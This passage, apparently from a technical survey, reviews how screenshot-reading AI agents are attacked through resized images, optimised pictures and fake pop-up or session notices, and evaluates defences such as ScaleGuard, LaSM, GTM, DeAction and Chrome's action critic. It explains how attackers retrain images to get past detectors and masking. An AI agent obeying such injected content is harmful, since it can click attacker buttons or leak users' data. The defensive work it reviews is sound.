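| 224 × 224 | 2.3 times | 6.9% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 times | 5.6% |

Ordinary screenshots rarely shrink by a factor of eight. Fitting a 3840 × 2160 display into the 1.15 megapixels that the Claude 4.6 models accept reduces its width by a factor of about 2.7, which lies between the second and third rows. These pictures were made for a reduction of eight, but an attacker could make one for 2.7.

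The effect on agents was small. When the pictures appeared on web pages with attacker-owned controls, Gemini 3 Flash took an action the attacker wanted in 4.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 3.7%, compared with 2.3% and 1.7% for baseline images. If each figure comes from the full 300 cases, the differences are five or six cases per model and could be due to chance.

The experiment still shows why a detector needs to read the screenshot at the same scale as the model. A detector that reads the full-size screenshot can miss a message that appears only after the service shrinks the image. If the detector reads a smaller copy than the model does, it can miss small print the model can read. The defender can avoid both problems by shrinking the screenshot to fit the model's limit and sending that copy to both the detector and the agent.

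When the defender doesn't know how the service will resize the image, a detector can check several sizes. ScaleGuard, which Zhao and colleagues also developed, compares the text in one large view with the text in nine smaller ones, made at three sizes by three methods. It rejects the image if the smaller views consistently contain text that the large view doesn't. On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard reduced the ASR from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attacker retrained once against the detector, it reduced the ASR on 40 new images from 42.5% to 15.0%.

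ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 harmless images across the two tests. Its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the harmless images were counterparts of the attack pictures, not ordinary web pages. Reading ten views of every screenshot would also take time, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much.

### Shifting the screenshot at random

A defender can try to disrupt an optimised image by shifting the whole screenshot a random distance before the model reads it. The software fills the exposed edge with a plain colour and later subtracts the shift from the model's click coordinates so the click lands in the right place on the real screen.

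The position test by Liu and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the benefit. Their image produced the attacker's text in 91.7% of trials at its trained position and never at the eight positions around it. If random shifting made all nine positions equally likely, the expected rate would be:

(1/9 × 91.7%) + (8/9 × 0%) ≈ 10.2%

A fixed shift would be less useful, because an attacker who discovered it could train the image for the shifted position. With nine equally likely positions, an attacker who trains for only one has a one-in-nine chance of being right.

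This estimate assumes that shifting the screenshot has the same effect as moving the image on the page. Liu and colleagues moved the image while the page stayed still, which also changed its surroundings. Shifting the whole screenshot preserves the surroundings and changes only how the pixels fall on the model's grid of squares. If the new surroundings caused some of the failures, random shifting would help less than estimated. The shifts would also have to be as large as those in the test. A shift by a whole number of squares might do little, because each square of the image would still contain the same pixels.

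If the true rate at the trained position were 62%, the low end of the plausible range, the expected rate would be 6.9%. Both figures count text the model writes, not commands the agent carries out.

Choosing a new shift for each screenshot would weaken the protection, because an agent usually looks at a page several times and each new shift would give the attacker another chance. If each attempt independently had a 10.2% probability of success, the probability of at least one success would be 42% after five screenshots and 66% after ten. Using the same shift throughout a visit would avoid most of this increase, because an image that failed on the first screenshot would probably fail on the rest.

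The estimate also assumes that the attacker has not prepared for shifts. Random shifting might have little effect on images trained for many positions, such as Chameleon's, and would mainly stop attackers who don't know about the defence or don't train against it.

Random shifting doesn't help against a legible sentence. The session notice should succeed about equally often at all nine positions, so moving it among them wouldn't change its average success rate. The single lines in *Repeat-After-Me* were much weaker away from the top of the image, but a small shift would leave a line placed at the top close to it. A shift large enough to move the line away from the top would push part of the page out of the screenshot.

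### Cropping, rescaling and purifying

Cropping a strip from the edge of the screenshot and enlarging the rest to the original size shifts and rescales the page's contents, but the missing strip may contain a menu or button that the agent needs. Rescaling alone keeps the whole page. Rescaling by a random amount should weaken images that depend on resolution, such as Navot's altered ads and the optimised images in *MIRAGE*, unless the attacker trains them for several sizes.

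Purification alters a picture, for example by blurring or compressing it, to try to remove an attacker's changes while preserving what the picture shows. Zhao and colleagues tested five such alterations on 100 of their scale-dependent pictures, using a model that described each image. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 68% of the time. The rate was 67% with each of two smoothing methods and with averaging of neighbouring pixels, 69% with JPEG compression followed by averaging, and 68% with random parts of the image masked.

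These alterations failed because they remove the fine detail that conceals the hidden message and leave the broad light and dark areas that form it. Purification might still work against the pool picture, whose effect depends on small changes to individual pixels. A defence against one type of image attack can therefore leave another untouched, or even help it. For example, shrinking the screenshot might disrupt a tuned picture but reveal a message made to appear at the smaller size.

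Altering the screenshot has the same limit against written injections as random shifting. An agent needs to read room prices and button labels, so the alterations must leave ordinary text legible. An injected session notice in the same size and colours will stay legible too.

Altering the image can also make the agent click in the wrong place. Software can subtract a known shift exactly, but the model's accuracy may change when a page has a blank margin or an unfamiliar size. Shrinking the screenshot also magnifies errors. If the software halves the screenshot's width and the model misses the centre of a checkbox by five pixels, the click lands ten pixels from the centre on the real screen. That misses a 16-pixel checkbox, whose edge is eight pixels from its centre.

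Blurring also makes small controls harder to find. Zhao and colleagues asked a model what an image contained, so their tests don't measure how accurately an agent clicks. Before using any of these alterations, a defender would have to measure how often the agent still hits the right control on harmless pages, especially small controls such as checkboxes and calendar days.

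## Making the model itself resist injected content

An injection that gets past the page filter and the screenshot detector can still fail if the model doesn't act on it. Some defences change how strongly each part of the screen affects the model's answer. Others change which messages the model treats as instructions. The optimised picture of a pool contains no instruction, so only the first kind of defence could weaken it. Either kind might work against the false session notice.

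### Strengthening chosen layers

A model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module lets tokens draw information from one another, and a feed-forward module (MLP) then transforms each token on its own. Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *LaSM*, strengthened both modules in some of the layers without retraining the model. If *X*ₗ is the input to layer *l*, a strengthened layer computes:

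*X*′ = *X*ₗ + *α* · Attention(Norm(*X*ₗ))

*X*ₗ₊₁ = *X*′ + *α* · MLP(Norm(*X*′))

Norm rescales its input, while *α* is 1 in an ordinary layer and slightly higher in a strengthened one. The change is larger than the equations suggest, because the researchers multiply every weight matrix inside each module by *α*. Attention scores depend on the product of two of these matrices, so *α* = 1.1 increases the scores by about 21%. Larger scores concentrate attention on the tokens that already scored highest, which helps only if those tokens are relevant to the user's task.

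To choose the layers, Yan and colleagues first compared cases in which Qwen2-VL-7B closed a pop-up with cases in which it chose something else, such as the confirm button. Its attention differed most in layers 21 to 26 of 28, but strengthening those layers made the model worse at closing pop-ups. The researchers then strengthened all 28 layers, stopped strengthening layers from the top down until performance dropped, and did the same from the bottom up, which left layers 7 to 18. The defence also needed both modules. On one set of pop-ups, the model closed 8.1% without any change, less than 1% with only one module strengthened, and 84.8% with both.

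The main test used 2,400 screenshots, made by adding 12 styles of pop-up to 200 originals. Some pop-ups had a message related to the user's request, and others had an unrelated one. The researchers measured the defence success rate (DSR), the share of cases in which the model closed the pop-up. They also compared two kinds of prompt and a form of training, described later in this section.

| Defence | Qwen2-VL-7B, unrelated | Qwen2-VL-7B, related | LLaVA-v1.6-13B, unrelated | LLaVA-v1.6-13B, related |
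|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 14.8% | 68.6% | 60.8% |
| LaSM | 66.4% | 68.3% | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| Warning to ignore pop-ups | 39.5% | 42.8% | 28.7% | 38.4% |
| Instruction to close useless pages | 96.3% | 92.7% | 84.7% | 75.2% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 15.9% | 10.5% | 52.3% | 44.9% |

The paper's introduction claims more than this, including a DSR of 100% for LLaVA in every setting, which its own results contradict.

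Any change that makes the model more likely to close things would also tend to raise these figures, because every screenshot contained a pop-up. A model that always chose the close button would have scored 100%, and the prompt listed that button first among its example answers. The result was also sensitive to *α*. According to the supplement to *LaSM*, Qwen2-VL-7B closed 1.4% of pop-ups with *α* at 1.00, 94.8% at 1.10 and 16.1% at 1.30. At 1.4 it wrote the name of the close button repeatedly.

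### What LaSM costs on ordinary steps

A second test added one pop-up to each of 224 phone tasks that the agent OS-Atlas-Pro-7B could complete without error, so it also included steps without pop-ups. With the pop-up at the top of the screen, the agent completed 42 tasks without LaSM and 68 with it. LaSM lowered the share of correct steps from 80.0% to 78.7%, which the researchers describe as a minimal effect on normal performance.

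That average understates the loss on ordinary steps because it also includes the pop-up steps, where LaSM helped. The agent closed about 44 of the 224 pop-ups without LaSM and 94 with it. By subtraction, it got about 2 of the 687 ordinary steps wrong without LaSM and about 64 (9%) with it. The choice of tasks exaggerates the damage, since the agent had already performed all of these steps correctly and LaSM had no errors to fix. But the agent also failed a larger share of tasks after closing the pop-up, about 2 of 44 without LaSM and 26 of 94 with it.

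The LaSM paper states that the method is not designed to distinguish harmful pop-ups from harmless ones, such as a genuine request to save a file. It reports that the agent still handled legitimate dialogs correctly, but gives no false alarm rate. On the booking page, an agent that closed the session notice might also close the site's own calendar.

The same test provides evidence that the earlier pop-up experiments lacked, because the researchers moved an identical pop-up vertically:

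| Position of pop-up | Closed without LaSM | Closed with LaSM | Tasks completed without LaSM | Tasks completed with LaSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 19.6% | 41.9% | 18.8% | 30.4% |
| Middle | 33.9% | 42.9% | 32.1% | 35.3% |
| Bottom | 38.8% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 46.9% |

LaSM's design doesn't take position into account, yet it helped much less in the middle of the screen than at the top or bottom. It narrowed the gap between the best and worst positions for closing the pop-up only from 19 points to 17. The agent did worst with the pop-up at the top, as the models in *Repeat-After-Me* did with single lines of text. But ignoring the pop-up also counted as a failure, so the figures don't show how often the agent pressed the attacker's button.

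LaSM requires access to the model's weights and a new search for each model. Its benefit also varied. For two newer agents based on Qwen3-VL, the DSR rose only from 1.9% to 34.6% (GELab-Zero-4B) and from 15.2% to 29.9% (MAI-UI-8B).

### Muting suspect image tokens

An optimised attack image may depend on only a few of the tokens the model encodes it into. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, tested this by replacing short runs of an attack image's tokens with zeros. Most replacements made little difference, but a few runs were essential to the attack. Their defence, gradient token masking (GTM), is designed to find and mask those tokens.

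GTM first lets the model process the image and the user's request up to the point where it would write its first word. The model's last layer then holds a vector, **h**₁, from which it predicts that word. For each image token *e*ⱼ, GTM calculates how much a small change in the token would alter the length of this vector:

*s*ⱼ = ‖∇ₑⱼ ‖**h**₁‖₂‖₂

GTM ranks image tokens by their influence, sets the top 5% to zero, and then lets the model answer. It can therefore find influential tokens anywhere in the image, including those outside the attacker's region that picked up the attack's effect during encoding.

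A simpler score would measure each token's influence on the probability of the answer's first word. This helps the defender little if the attacker's answer starts with the same word as the normal one. GTM's score is meant to solve this, and the researchers prove that it ranks tokens almost as a calculation on the whole answer would. However, the proof assumes that the influences on the later words point in roughly the same direction as **h**₁, which the researchers don't verify. In a test where the first words matched, the ASR was 30.9% with the simpler score and 24.6% with GTM's. When they differed, it was 0.9% with both. Agents often write their actions in a fixed format that starts the same way every time, so the higher figures may be more relevant to them.

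### Stationary patches, moving patches and DiffPure

The tests of GTM used vision-language models that answered questions about images. None involved a GUI agent, a click or a live page. In the tests most relevant to screen position, the attacker controlled a square patch that either stayed in one place or could move. The aim was to make the model write a chosen text or leak the user's words through an email command:

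| Patch | Chosen text, no defence | Chosen text, GTM | Leak, no defence | Leak, GTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, 80 pixels | 100.0% | 0.0% | 98.2% | 0.0% |
| Stationary, 100 pixels | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Moving, 320 pixels | 48.2% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Moving, 400 pixels | 9.1% | 2.7% | 41.8% | 1.8% |

GTM stopped every stationary patch, but more than a quarter of the successful attacks remained in two of the moving-patch tests. The moving patches were also much larger, so their movement may not be the cause. A large patch could spread its effect over more tokens than GTM removes. In a 1280 × 720 screenshot, 5% of the area is a square about 215 pixels wide, roughly half the area of a 300 × 300 ad card. The zero in the third row for leaks is not evidence that the defence works, because that attack already failed without it.

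DiffPure, an older defence, adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise, along with the attacker's changes. It reduced the ASR to zero for all eight combinations, and also stopped every attack in another set of tests, where the attacker could slightly alter the whole image. In those tests, GTM's average ASR was 0–1.6%, depending on the model, compared with 90.5–99.6% without a defence.

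But DiffPure also damages text. In one example, a model asked to add the prices of two bottles of wine answered $233.98 after DiffPure altered the picture, when the correct total was $249.98. An agent looking for the cheapest room would face the same problem. DiffPure raised the time per answer from 3.28 to 7.22 seconds, whereas GTM raised it to 3.50.

GTM can also reduce the model's ability to understand images, although the main text of *Localize and Neutralize* reports almost no loss of ability. An appendix shows that accuracy at recognising tiny objects fell from 67.6% to 61.8%, and the score on a general test of image understanding fell from 62.3 to 56.8. GTM removes 5% of the tokens from every image, whether or not it contains an attack. On a harmless booking page, the most influential tokens could be the ones that show the lowest price or the search button. How often an agent would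 then click in the wrong place is unknown.

An attacker who knows about the masking can also prepare for it. The researchers tested this with images meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. In one approach, the attacker repeatedly masked the most influential tokens during training so that the image would work without them. This raised the ASR under GTM from 0% to 31.8%, compared with 68.2% without a defence, when pixels could change by up to 64 on a scale of 256, the looser of the two limits tested.

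GTM is designed to defend against altered pixels. The session notice is legible text, and the model might still understand it after a few tokens are muted, so these results don't show that GTM would stop it.

### Steering the model's internal values

Activation steering changes a model's internal numerical values as it generates text. A developer finds a direction in those values that distinguishes unwanted answers from acceptable ones, then steers the model away from the unwanted ones. *Localize and Neutralize* compares ASTRA, a defence of this type, with GTM. On images designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, ASTRA reduced the attack success rate from 68–97% to 14–32%, while GTM reduced it to below 1%. Against two attacks that altered both the image and the accompanying text, the success rate with ASTRA was still 45%.

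Steering doesn't require locating the attack on the screen, but nobody in this comparison varied the attack's position. It is also unclear how well steering would work for agents. A request for instructions to break into a network differs in content from an ordinary request, but booking the attacker's hotel can involve exactly the same clicks as booking the cheapest one, so there may be no general direction that separates the two bookings.

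### Warning the agent in its prompt

The cheapest way to change what a model obeys is to add a warning to its instructions. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, tried this with pop-ups that usually displayed a summary of the user's own request. They measured the ASR as the share of steps with a pop-up on which the agent clicked it. One warning told the agent to ignore pop-ups, and a more specific one also told it to ignore instructions to click:

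| Agent | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo with screenshots | 93.3% | 95.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo with numbered elements | 91.8% | 93.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o with numbered elements | 62.1% | 60.3% | 60.2% |

The general warning had almost no effect. The specific warning reduced the ASR by a reported 25% in relative terms, which matches the fall in the average over the three rows. Individual reductions ranged from 3% to 44%.

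Repeating the warning at every step worked much better, at least on the screenshot agent, where the ASR fell to 5.9%. But the agent still clicked a pop-up at least once in 16 of the 50 tasks, because tasks could last up to 15 steps and the small risk at each step added up. It completed only 4 tasks, compared with 9 when there was no attack. A minor change to the attacker's wording raised the ASR to 10.4% and the number of tasks with at least one click to 22.

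Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that agents fail to follow such warnings because they can't distinguish pop-ups from the rest of the interface. The warning doesn't depend on where the pop-up is, and the researchers didn't test it in different positions. Position did matter to the attack. The screenshot agent clicked the pop-up on 93.3% of steps when it displayed the coordinates of its own centre, but on only 11.3% when it just asked the agent to click "here", because the agent had trouble locating it. Randomly shifting the screenshot might therefore also disrupt written attacks that give coordinates, since the coordinates would no longer match the pop-up's place in the image, although the click could still land on a large pop-up.

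The warnings in Yan and colleagues' comparison gave even less consistent results. Telling LLaVA to ignore pop-ups reduced its DSR from 68.6% to 28.7% for unrelated messages. The scoring may partly explain this drop, because a model that ignored the pop-up and continued its task counted as having failed. The instruction to close a page with nothing useful on it scored much higher, but it told the model to do almost exactly what the researchers counted as success. The supplement to *LaSM* acknowledges this and reports that the instruction was much less reliable on screens that also contained useful buttons.

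### Showing the agent worked examples

*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025) adds a few worked examples to the agent's conversation history, each showing a deceptive screen and a suitable response. Unlike a short warning, which only tells the model what to avoid, the examples show how to recognise it. They also establish a format in which the agent looks for risky or distracting elements and decides to ignore them before planning its action. The order matters, presumably because an agent that has already chosen to click the session notice may then justify the click.

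This method reduced the attack success rate by 91.2% for pop-ups and by an average of 74.6% for instructions planted in a page's HTML. If these are relative reductions, an attack that had succeeded 90% of the time would still succeed about 8% of the time with pop-ups and 23% with HTML instructions. The pop-up and HTML tests used different agents, which may explain part of the gap.

The examples show the model what deception looks like without specifying where it appears. A model might still learn to look in the places where the examples show it, and the reported tests don't rule this out. Asking for written reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe action either. Zhang, Yu and Yang found cases where an agent without this defence correctly explained that it needed to fill in a flight-search field, without mentioning the pop-up, but then clicked at the coordinates the pop-up gave. On the booking page,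 an agent could likewise write that it should ignore the session notice and still press the notice's button.

### Safety training and the alignment paradox

Training could make a model resist injected content without relying on a prompt. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, however, direct preference optimisation (DPO) made models less resistant. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. It reduced the DSR by 3 to 4 points on Qwen2-VL-7B and by about 16 points on LLaVA-v1.6-13B. The researchers believe that training a model to complete tasks made it more willing to follow pop-ups that seemed relevant to the task. But on LLaVA the DSR fell just as much for unrelated messages, which their explanation doesn't predict.

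It is also unclear whether this was safety training, because the paper describes the DPO method in one place as penalising unsafe behaviour and in another as improving task performance. The DSR counts a success only when the model closes the pop-up, so some of the extra failures may have come from a model that ignored the pop-up and continued with its work.

Lu and colleagues propose an "alignment paradox", in which better-aligned models may be easier to deceive with official-looking notices. Their evidence is that their software needed few rewrites against some models, and that the successful rewrites were often "trust" rewrites, which made the message look more official, rather than "urgency" rewrites.

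| Model | Average rewrites needed | Final ASR | Successful rewrites that used trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 1.18 | 61.4% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.18 | 84.7% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.28 | 68.4% | 91% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 1.30 | 59.5% | 98% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 1.71 | 59.3% | 24% |

GPT-4V is the only model the researchers describe as extensively trained for alignment. Attacks on it needed few rewrites, but its final attack success rate was lower than those of the two general-purpose Qwen models. Trust rewrites made up a larger share of the successes against three of the other four models, so GPT-4V was also less susceptible to official-looking messages than the paradox would suggest.

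Even those shares don't measure deference, because the software chose trust rewrites for agents that had closed the previous pop-up. A high share may only mean that the model tended to close pop-ups at first. More fundamentally, Lu and colleagues didn't measure how much alignment training each model had received.

To show that alignment training makes a model more deferential, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training. The DPO experiment made that comparison, but it is weak support for the paradox because of its unclear purpose and its scoring.

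### Comparing robustness figures

Newer models seem more resistant to standard attacks, which succeeded at low rates against the latest GPT and Claude models in tests by Guo and colleagues. Safety training may explain this, but the newer models also differ from their predecessors in general ability, so the tests don't isolate the effect of safety training. The agents in those tests read text, so the figures don't apply directly to agents that work from screenshots.

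A low ASR against a fixed message is also weak evidence that a model will resist a determined attacker. In *Repeat-After-Me*, refining the planted lines raised the ASR against Claude Opus 4.7 more than tenfold, and moving them away from the top of the image reversed most of that increase. A model's trained resistance may therefore vary with position, even if its developers never intended it to.

To interpret a developer's own robustness figure, a reader needs to know who wrote the attacks, how many attempts each attacker had, whether the model was tested alone or with its warnings and detectors running, and whether the rate is per step or per task. With the repeated warning, the ASR was 5.9% per step, but the agent clicked at least once in 32% of tasks, so a developer could truthfully report either number for the same agent. LaSM's DSR can't be converted into an ASR by subtracting it from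 100%, because an agent that ignores a pop-up counts as a failure under DSR but as safe under ASR. GTM's near-zero rates describe text that a model wrote about an image, so they can't be ranked against either measure.

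## Checking and limiting what the agent does

If the model still follows the false session notice and proposes a click on its sign-in button, software can block the click before the browser carries it out. The button opens the stranger's site wherever the notice appears on the booking page, so the software can judge the click by its effect without finding the injection that prompted it.

A checker's verdict is fully independent of where injected text appears on the screen only if the checker doesn't read the page. A checker that receives the screenshot also reads the injected text, which may influence it more in some positions than in others.

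To judge a click, the checker needs the user's task and the agent's earlier steps. For example, opening a calendar makes sense just before choosing a date. The checker also needs the element under the click and, if that element is a link, its destination.

### How DeAction judges an action

In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe DeAction, a guard that intercepts every action a computer-use agent proposes. They call an action aligned if it serves only the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. An aligned action may still be clumsy or fail.

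In the notation introduced earlier, *b* is the user's task, *I* the screenshot and *a* the proposed action. DeAction computes a verdict

*v* = *G*(*b*, *h*′, *I*, *a*)

where *h*′ is a written summary of the earlier steps. It receives the task and the history, but has to work out from the screenshot which element is under the click. It doesn't receive the link's destination.

DeAction first has a model quickly check whether the action is clearly a normal step of the task, such as opening the mail program to send an email. If it is, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a model examines the screenshot for injected instructions, works out what the action would do, predicts its consequences and compares them with the task.

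Another model writes a description for each step in the history by comparing the screenshots before and after the action. Each description takes about 41 tokens, compared with more than 1,000 for a screenshot, and the guard judged actions more accurately from the descriptions than from the screenshots. A stranger's words could still enter the history, since the model that writes it takes screenshots of the page as input.

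When DeAction flags an action, it sends its analysis to the agent, which proposes a different action. In the live tests, DeAction allowed up to three corrections. For the session notice, the feedback might be that comparing room prices doesn't require signing in. The feedback may also repeat the stranger's words to the agent, although it labels them as an injection.

The guard's instructions count clicking on "random ads or pop-ups" as off-task, even if the agent is only trying to close them. This should help against the session notice, but an agent may have to close a pop-up to reach the prices underneath. The instructions are more lenient about advice. If the user's goal is to consult someone, following that person's guidance doesn't count as misaligned. So if the user had asked the agent to message the hotel, the guard could let it follow instructions in the hotelier's reply.

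### What DeAction achieved

To test DeAction, Ning and colleagues collected 2,264 actions and had people label them. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions, 562 followed a malicious instruction on the screen. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction had 89.9% precision and 76.8% recall. Task Shield, an earlier method that compares actions with the user's task, had 61.3% precision and 73.6% recall with the same model. DeAction caught 89.9% of the actions that followed malicious instructions, but 73.8% of the agents' own harmful mistakes and 67.7% of other irrelevant actions.

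The live tests used 50 tasks on which earlier attacks had been especially successful, and a separate set of harmless tasks:

| Agent | ASR without DeAction | ASR with DeAction | Task success under attack, without | Task success under attack, with | Harmless task success, without | Harmless task success, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 6% | 44% | 76% | 42.9% | 40.7% |
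| OpenAI CUA | 42% | 4% | 82% | 84% | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% | 2% | 48% | 60% | 39.0% | 39.6% |

The remaining attack success rates represent three, two and one successful attacks in 50 tasks. Four other defences on OpenCUA-72B left attack success rates of 22–26%. The results for harmless tasks show no clear gain or loss from DeAction, partly because the figures without it come from a public leaderboard rather than new runs.

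These attacks used visible instructions, so the results don't show how well DeAction handles an optimised image. The guard also sometimes misjudged where a coordinate-based click would land, a grounding problem the agent shares. On a website, the agent's software could reduce such errors by looking up the element at those coordinates in the DOM and naming it for the guard.

### Where a click leads

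Any of the six pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues tested can lead to a sign-in form, a permission request or an immediate download. Two session notices can therefore look identical on screen but have different consequences, and a guard that receives only the screenshot can't distinguish them.

For an ordinary link, software can read the address in the HTML and compare it with the sites the task needs. If a button runs a script, there may be no address to read before the click. Software could check the actual address later, when the browser is about to load a page or send a form, and could also inspect each redirect. This check should cover downloads too, because a download can start without opening a new page.

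A destination check would stop the session notice's button from opening the stranger's site. It could also block a genuine sign-in if the booking site uses another company to manage accounts. The defender has to keep a list of allowed sign-in partners that the page can't add to, or the stranger could add their own site.

### Chrome's limits on sites and actions

Chrome's agent uses a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, to decide whether a proposed action matches the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about the action and can veto it. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* reports that after a veto, the agent must make a new plan or return control to the user.

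The critic doesn't read the page, so an injection's position can't influence it directly. Injected text might still reach the critic if the metadata include a button's label. The critic also lacks the context for some judgements. For example, it can't tell whether the agent has chosen the cheapest room without seeing the other prices on the page.

Chrome also limits which origins (roughly, website addresses) the agent can use. TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents* (2025) describes two kinds of permission, read-only and read-write. For the Lisbon search, the booking site might be read-write and a map site read-only, while the stranger's site should have no permission. The University of Washington researchers caution that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

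In June 2026, Google recommended similar limits to other developers in its guidance on WebMCP, which lets websites offer named functions for agents to call directly. Agents should use only origins relevant to the task, confirm actions with the user, and assume that a function changes something unless its description or annotations clearly mark it as read-only. The site supplies that mark, so a malicious site could presumably apply it falsely.

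Even a read-only function can lead to a leak. One that only displays the user's reservations gives the agent private information, which an injection could make it send elsewhere. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* reports that Chrome therefore advises websites to share even read-only functions with trusted origins only.

Origin checks also miss content that an outside company's script writes into the main page, because the browser treats it as the site's own. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, recorded which scripts created or changed each element on 1,270 real pages. The browser's records missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed, including 92.2% of those that could submit a form. Chrome hides frames from unrelated origins, but a session notice added by an advertiser's script would pass that check as part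 of the booking site. A limit on where the agent can navigate could still stop the click.

### Carrying data from one site to another

An agent that can read several sites and also type can carry information between them. The University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers for this weakness in January and February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages:

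| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Types text on the user's request | Types text on the page's instruction | Reads masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | With permission | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | If logged in |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | In Auto Browse mode | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
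| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Except passwords | No | No |

Four of the browsers could both read frames from other sites and type, so a successful injection could make them carry data across sites. The researchers demonstrated the theft only on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, where the main page could take data from a frame and a frame could take data from the main page. The second case is more relevant to the booking page, where the stranger controls an ad.

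Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini met the conditions for the attack but refused to follow the instructions on the test page. Their refusal is weak evidence of resistance, because the researchers didn't try sophisticated injections. The test also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage, since the user's prompt told the agent to follow the page's instructions. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack.

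Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript inside pages and frames. A guard that checks only clicks and typing would miss changes made this way. Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer partly because they did less. They withheld even same-site frames, and none could type into a page.

Some leaks between sites don't involve a suspicious action. If an agent reads a false telephone number on a page impersonating the user's bank, it may keep the number in its chat history and repeat it when the user later asks how to call the bank. The page contains no injected instruction, and an action guard has only an answer to the user's question to check.

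*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) also concludes that the browser's existing rules are not enough to prevent such data flows. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to the agents.

### Separating logged-in sessions

All the browsers in the University of Washington study could let their agents see pages as the logged-in user sees them. Atlas in Agent Mode did so only after the user switched it to a logged-in state, but that setting persisted, so it could stay on for later tasks.

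A defender can run the search for room prices in a separate browser profile with no saved logins, so an injected review can't make the agent cancel the user's reservation. The session notice could still open a fake sign-in form, but the agent would have no password to enter unless the user had supplied one. Changing a reservation or seeing members' prices requires a login, so the agent can't do either from the separate profile.

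### Limiting an action to one element

Iqbal's system, INTACT, limits what an injection can make the agent do elsewhere on the page. A model receives one page element at a time, along with the user's task and a record of earlier operations, but not the text of other elements. It decides whether the agent should click the element, type into it or select something from it. Ordinary code then rejects any operation the element doesn't support, and prompts the user before the agent acts on third-party elements. Prismata also uses code to enforce its read-only marking, but its agent still plans from the whole filtered page.

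Under INTACT, a guest's review that tells the agent to press "Cancel reservation" has little power, because the model can't choose that button while it is reading the review. The review's position doesn't affect this limit, but it can affect whether the agent finishes the task. INTACT first chooses which part of the page to work through, and a decoy could lead it to choose the wrong one.

Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 pages with a model told to obey injections. A planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks, while 12.8% (140 attacks) got through INTACT's planner. In 8 of these, the model tried to click a note that had no click function, so the code would have rejected the operation. The other 132 would have reached the user as requests for consent. These attacks tried to make the agent copy page data into the attacker's field, but the planner never copied the data.

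The session notice resembles these attacks because it is designed to get a click on its own button. If an advertiser's script had inserted the notice, INTACT would require the user's consent for the click. But INTACT trusts everything the booking site's own servers deliver, so it would treat a hotelier's listing as the site's own content and wouldn't require consent for a click on a link in it.

INTACT also can't compare values across elements, so in this form it couldn't find the cheapest room. Iqbal estimates that isolation disrupts 3.7% of tasks. A model judged 10.0% of INTACT's plans inappropriate for the task, compared with 4.9% for the whole-page planner. INTACT's planning took 83.2 seconds per task instead of 2.5, although Iqbal expects running the steps in parallel to remove most of the delay.

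### The booking page under these checks

The pool picture is hardest to stop when it belongs to a hotel's listing. Suppose it makes the agent open that hotel's page instead of the cheapest hotel's. The click leads to a real hotel on the right site during a hotel search, so a destination check would not flag it. DeAction could detect the error only by comparing the prices itself, and its fast check might approve the click first.

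If the same picture is in the ad slot, the click probably leads to another site, so a limit on origins could stop it, and DeAction's rule about ads might too. If an optimised image instead makes the agent write a terminal command, even a guard that doesn't recognise the image should be able to reject the command, because it has no plausible connection with room prices.

A price search gives DeAction good grounds to reject the session notice. Those grounds would be weaker if the user had asked the agent to change a reservation, because signing in is a normal part of that task. The destination check works equally well in both cases, as long as the stranger's site isn't on the allowed list.

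User confirmation is more useful if it shows facts that the browser has checked. For example, a request that names the site about to receive the password gives the user a chance to notice a deception that a request to "continue signing in" would only repeat. Before a payment, the user can check the hotel and the price, but may not know that the agent passed over a cheaper room. Listing the alternatives next to the chosen room would help the user notice this in the pool picture example.

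### Interruptions and confirmation fatigue

Browser makers differ on how often an agent should stop for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Agent required approval for sensitive operations, while Comet continued on its own once the user had started it. Chrome requires explicit approval for purchases and for access to banking and medical sites, according to *Google explains how Chrome secures agentic AI features with human oversight guardrails*. WebMCP's draft specification lets a function request the user's input while it runs, but Google (2026) says that how to manage consent across different parties is still under discussion.

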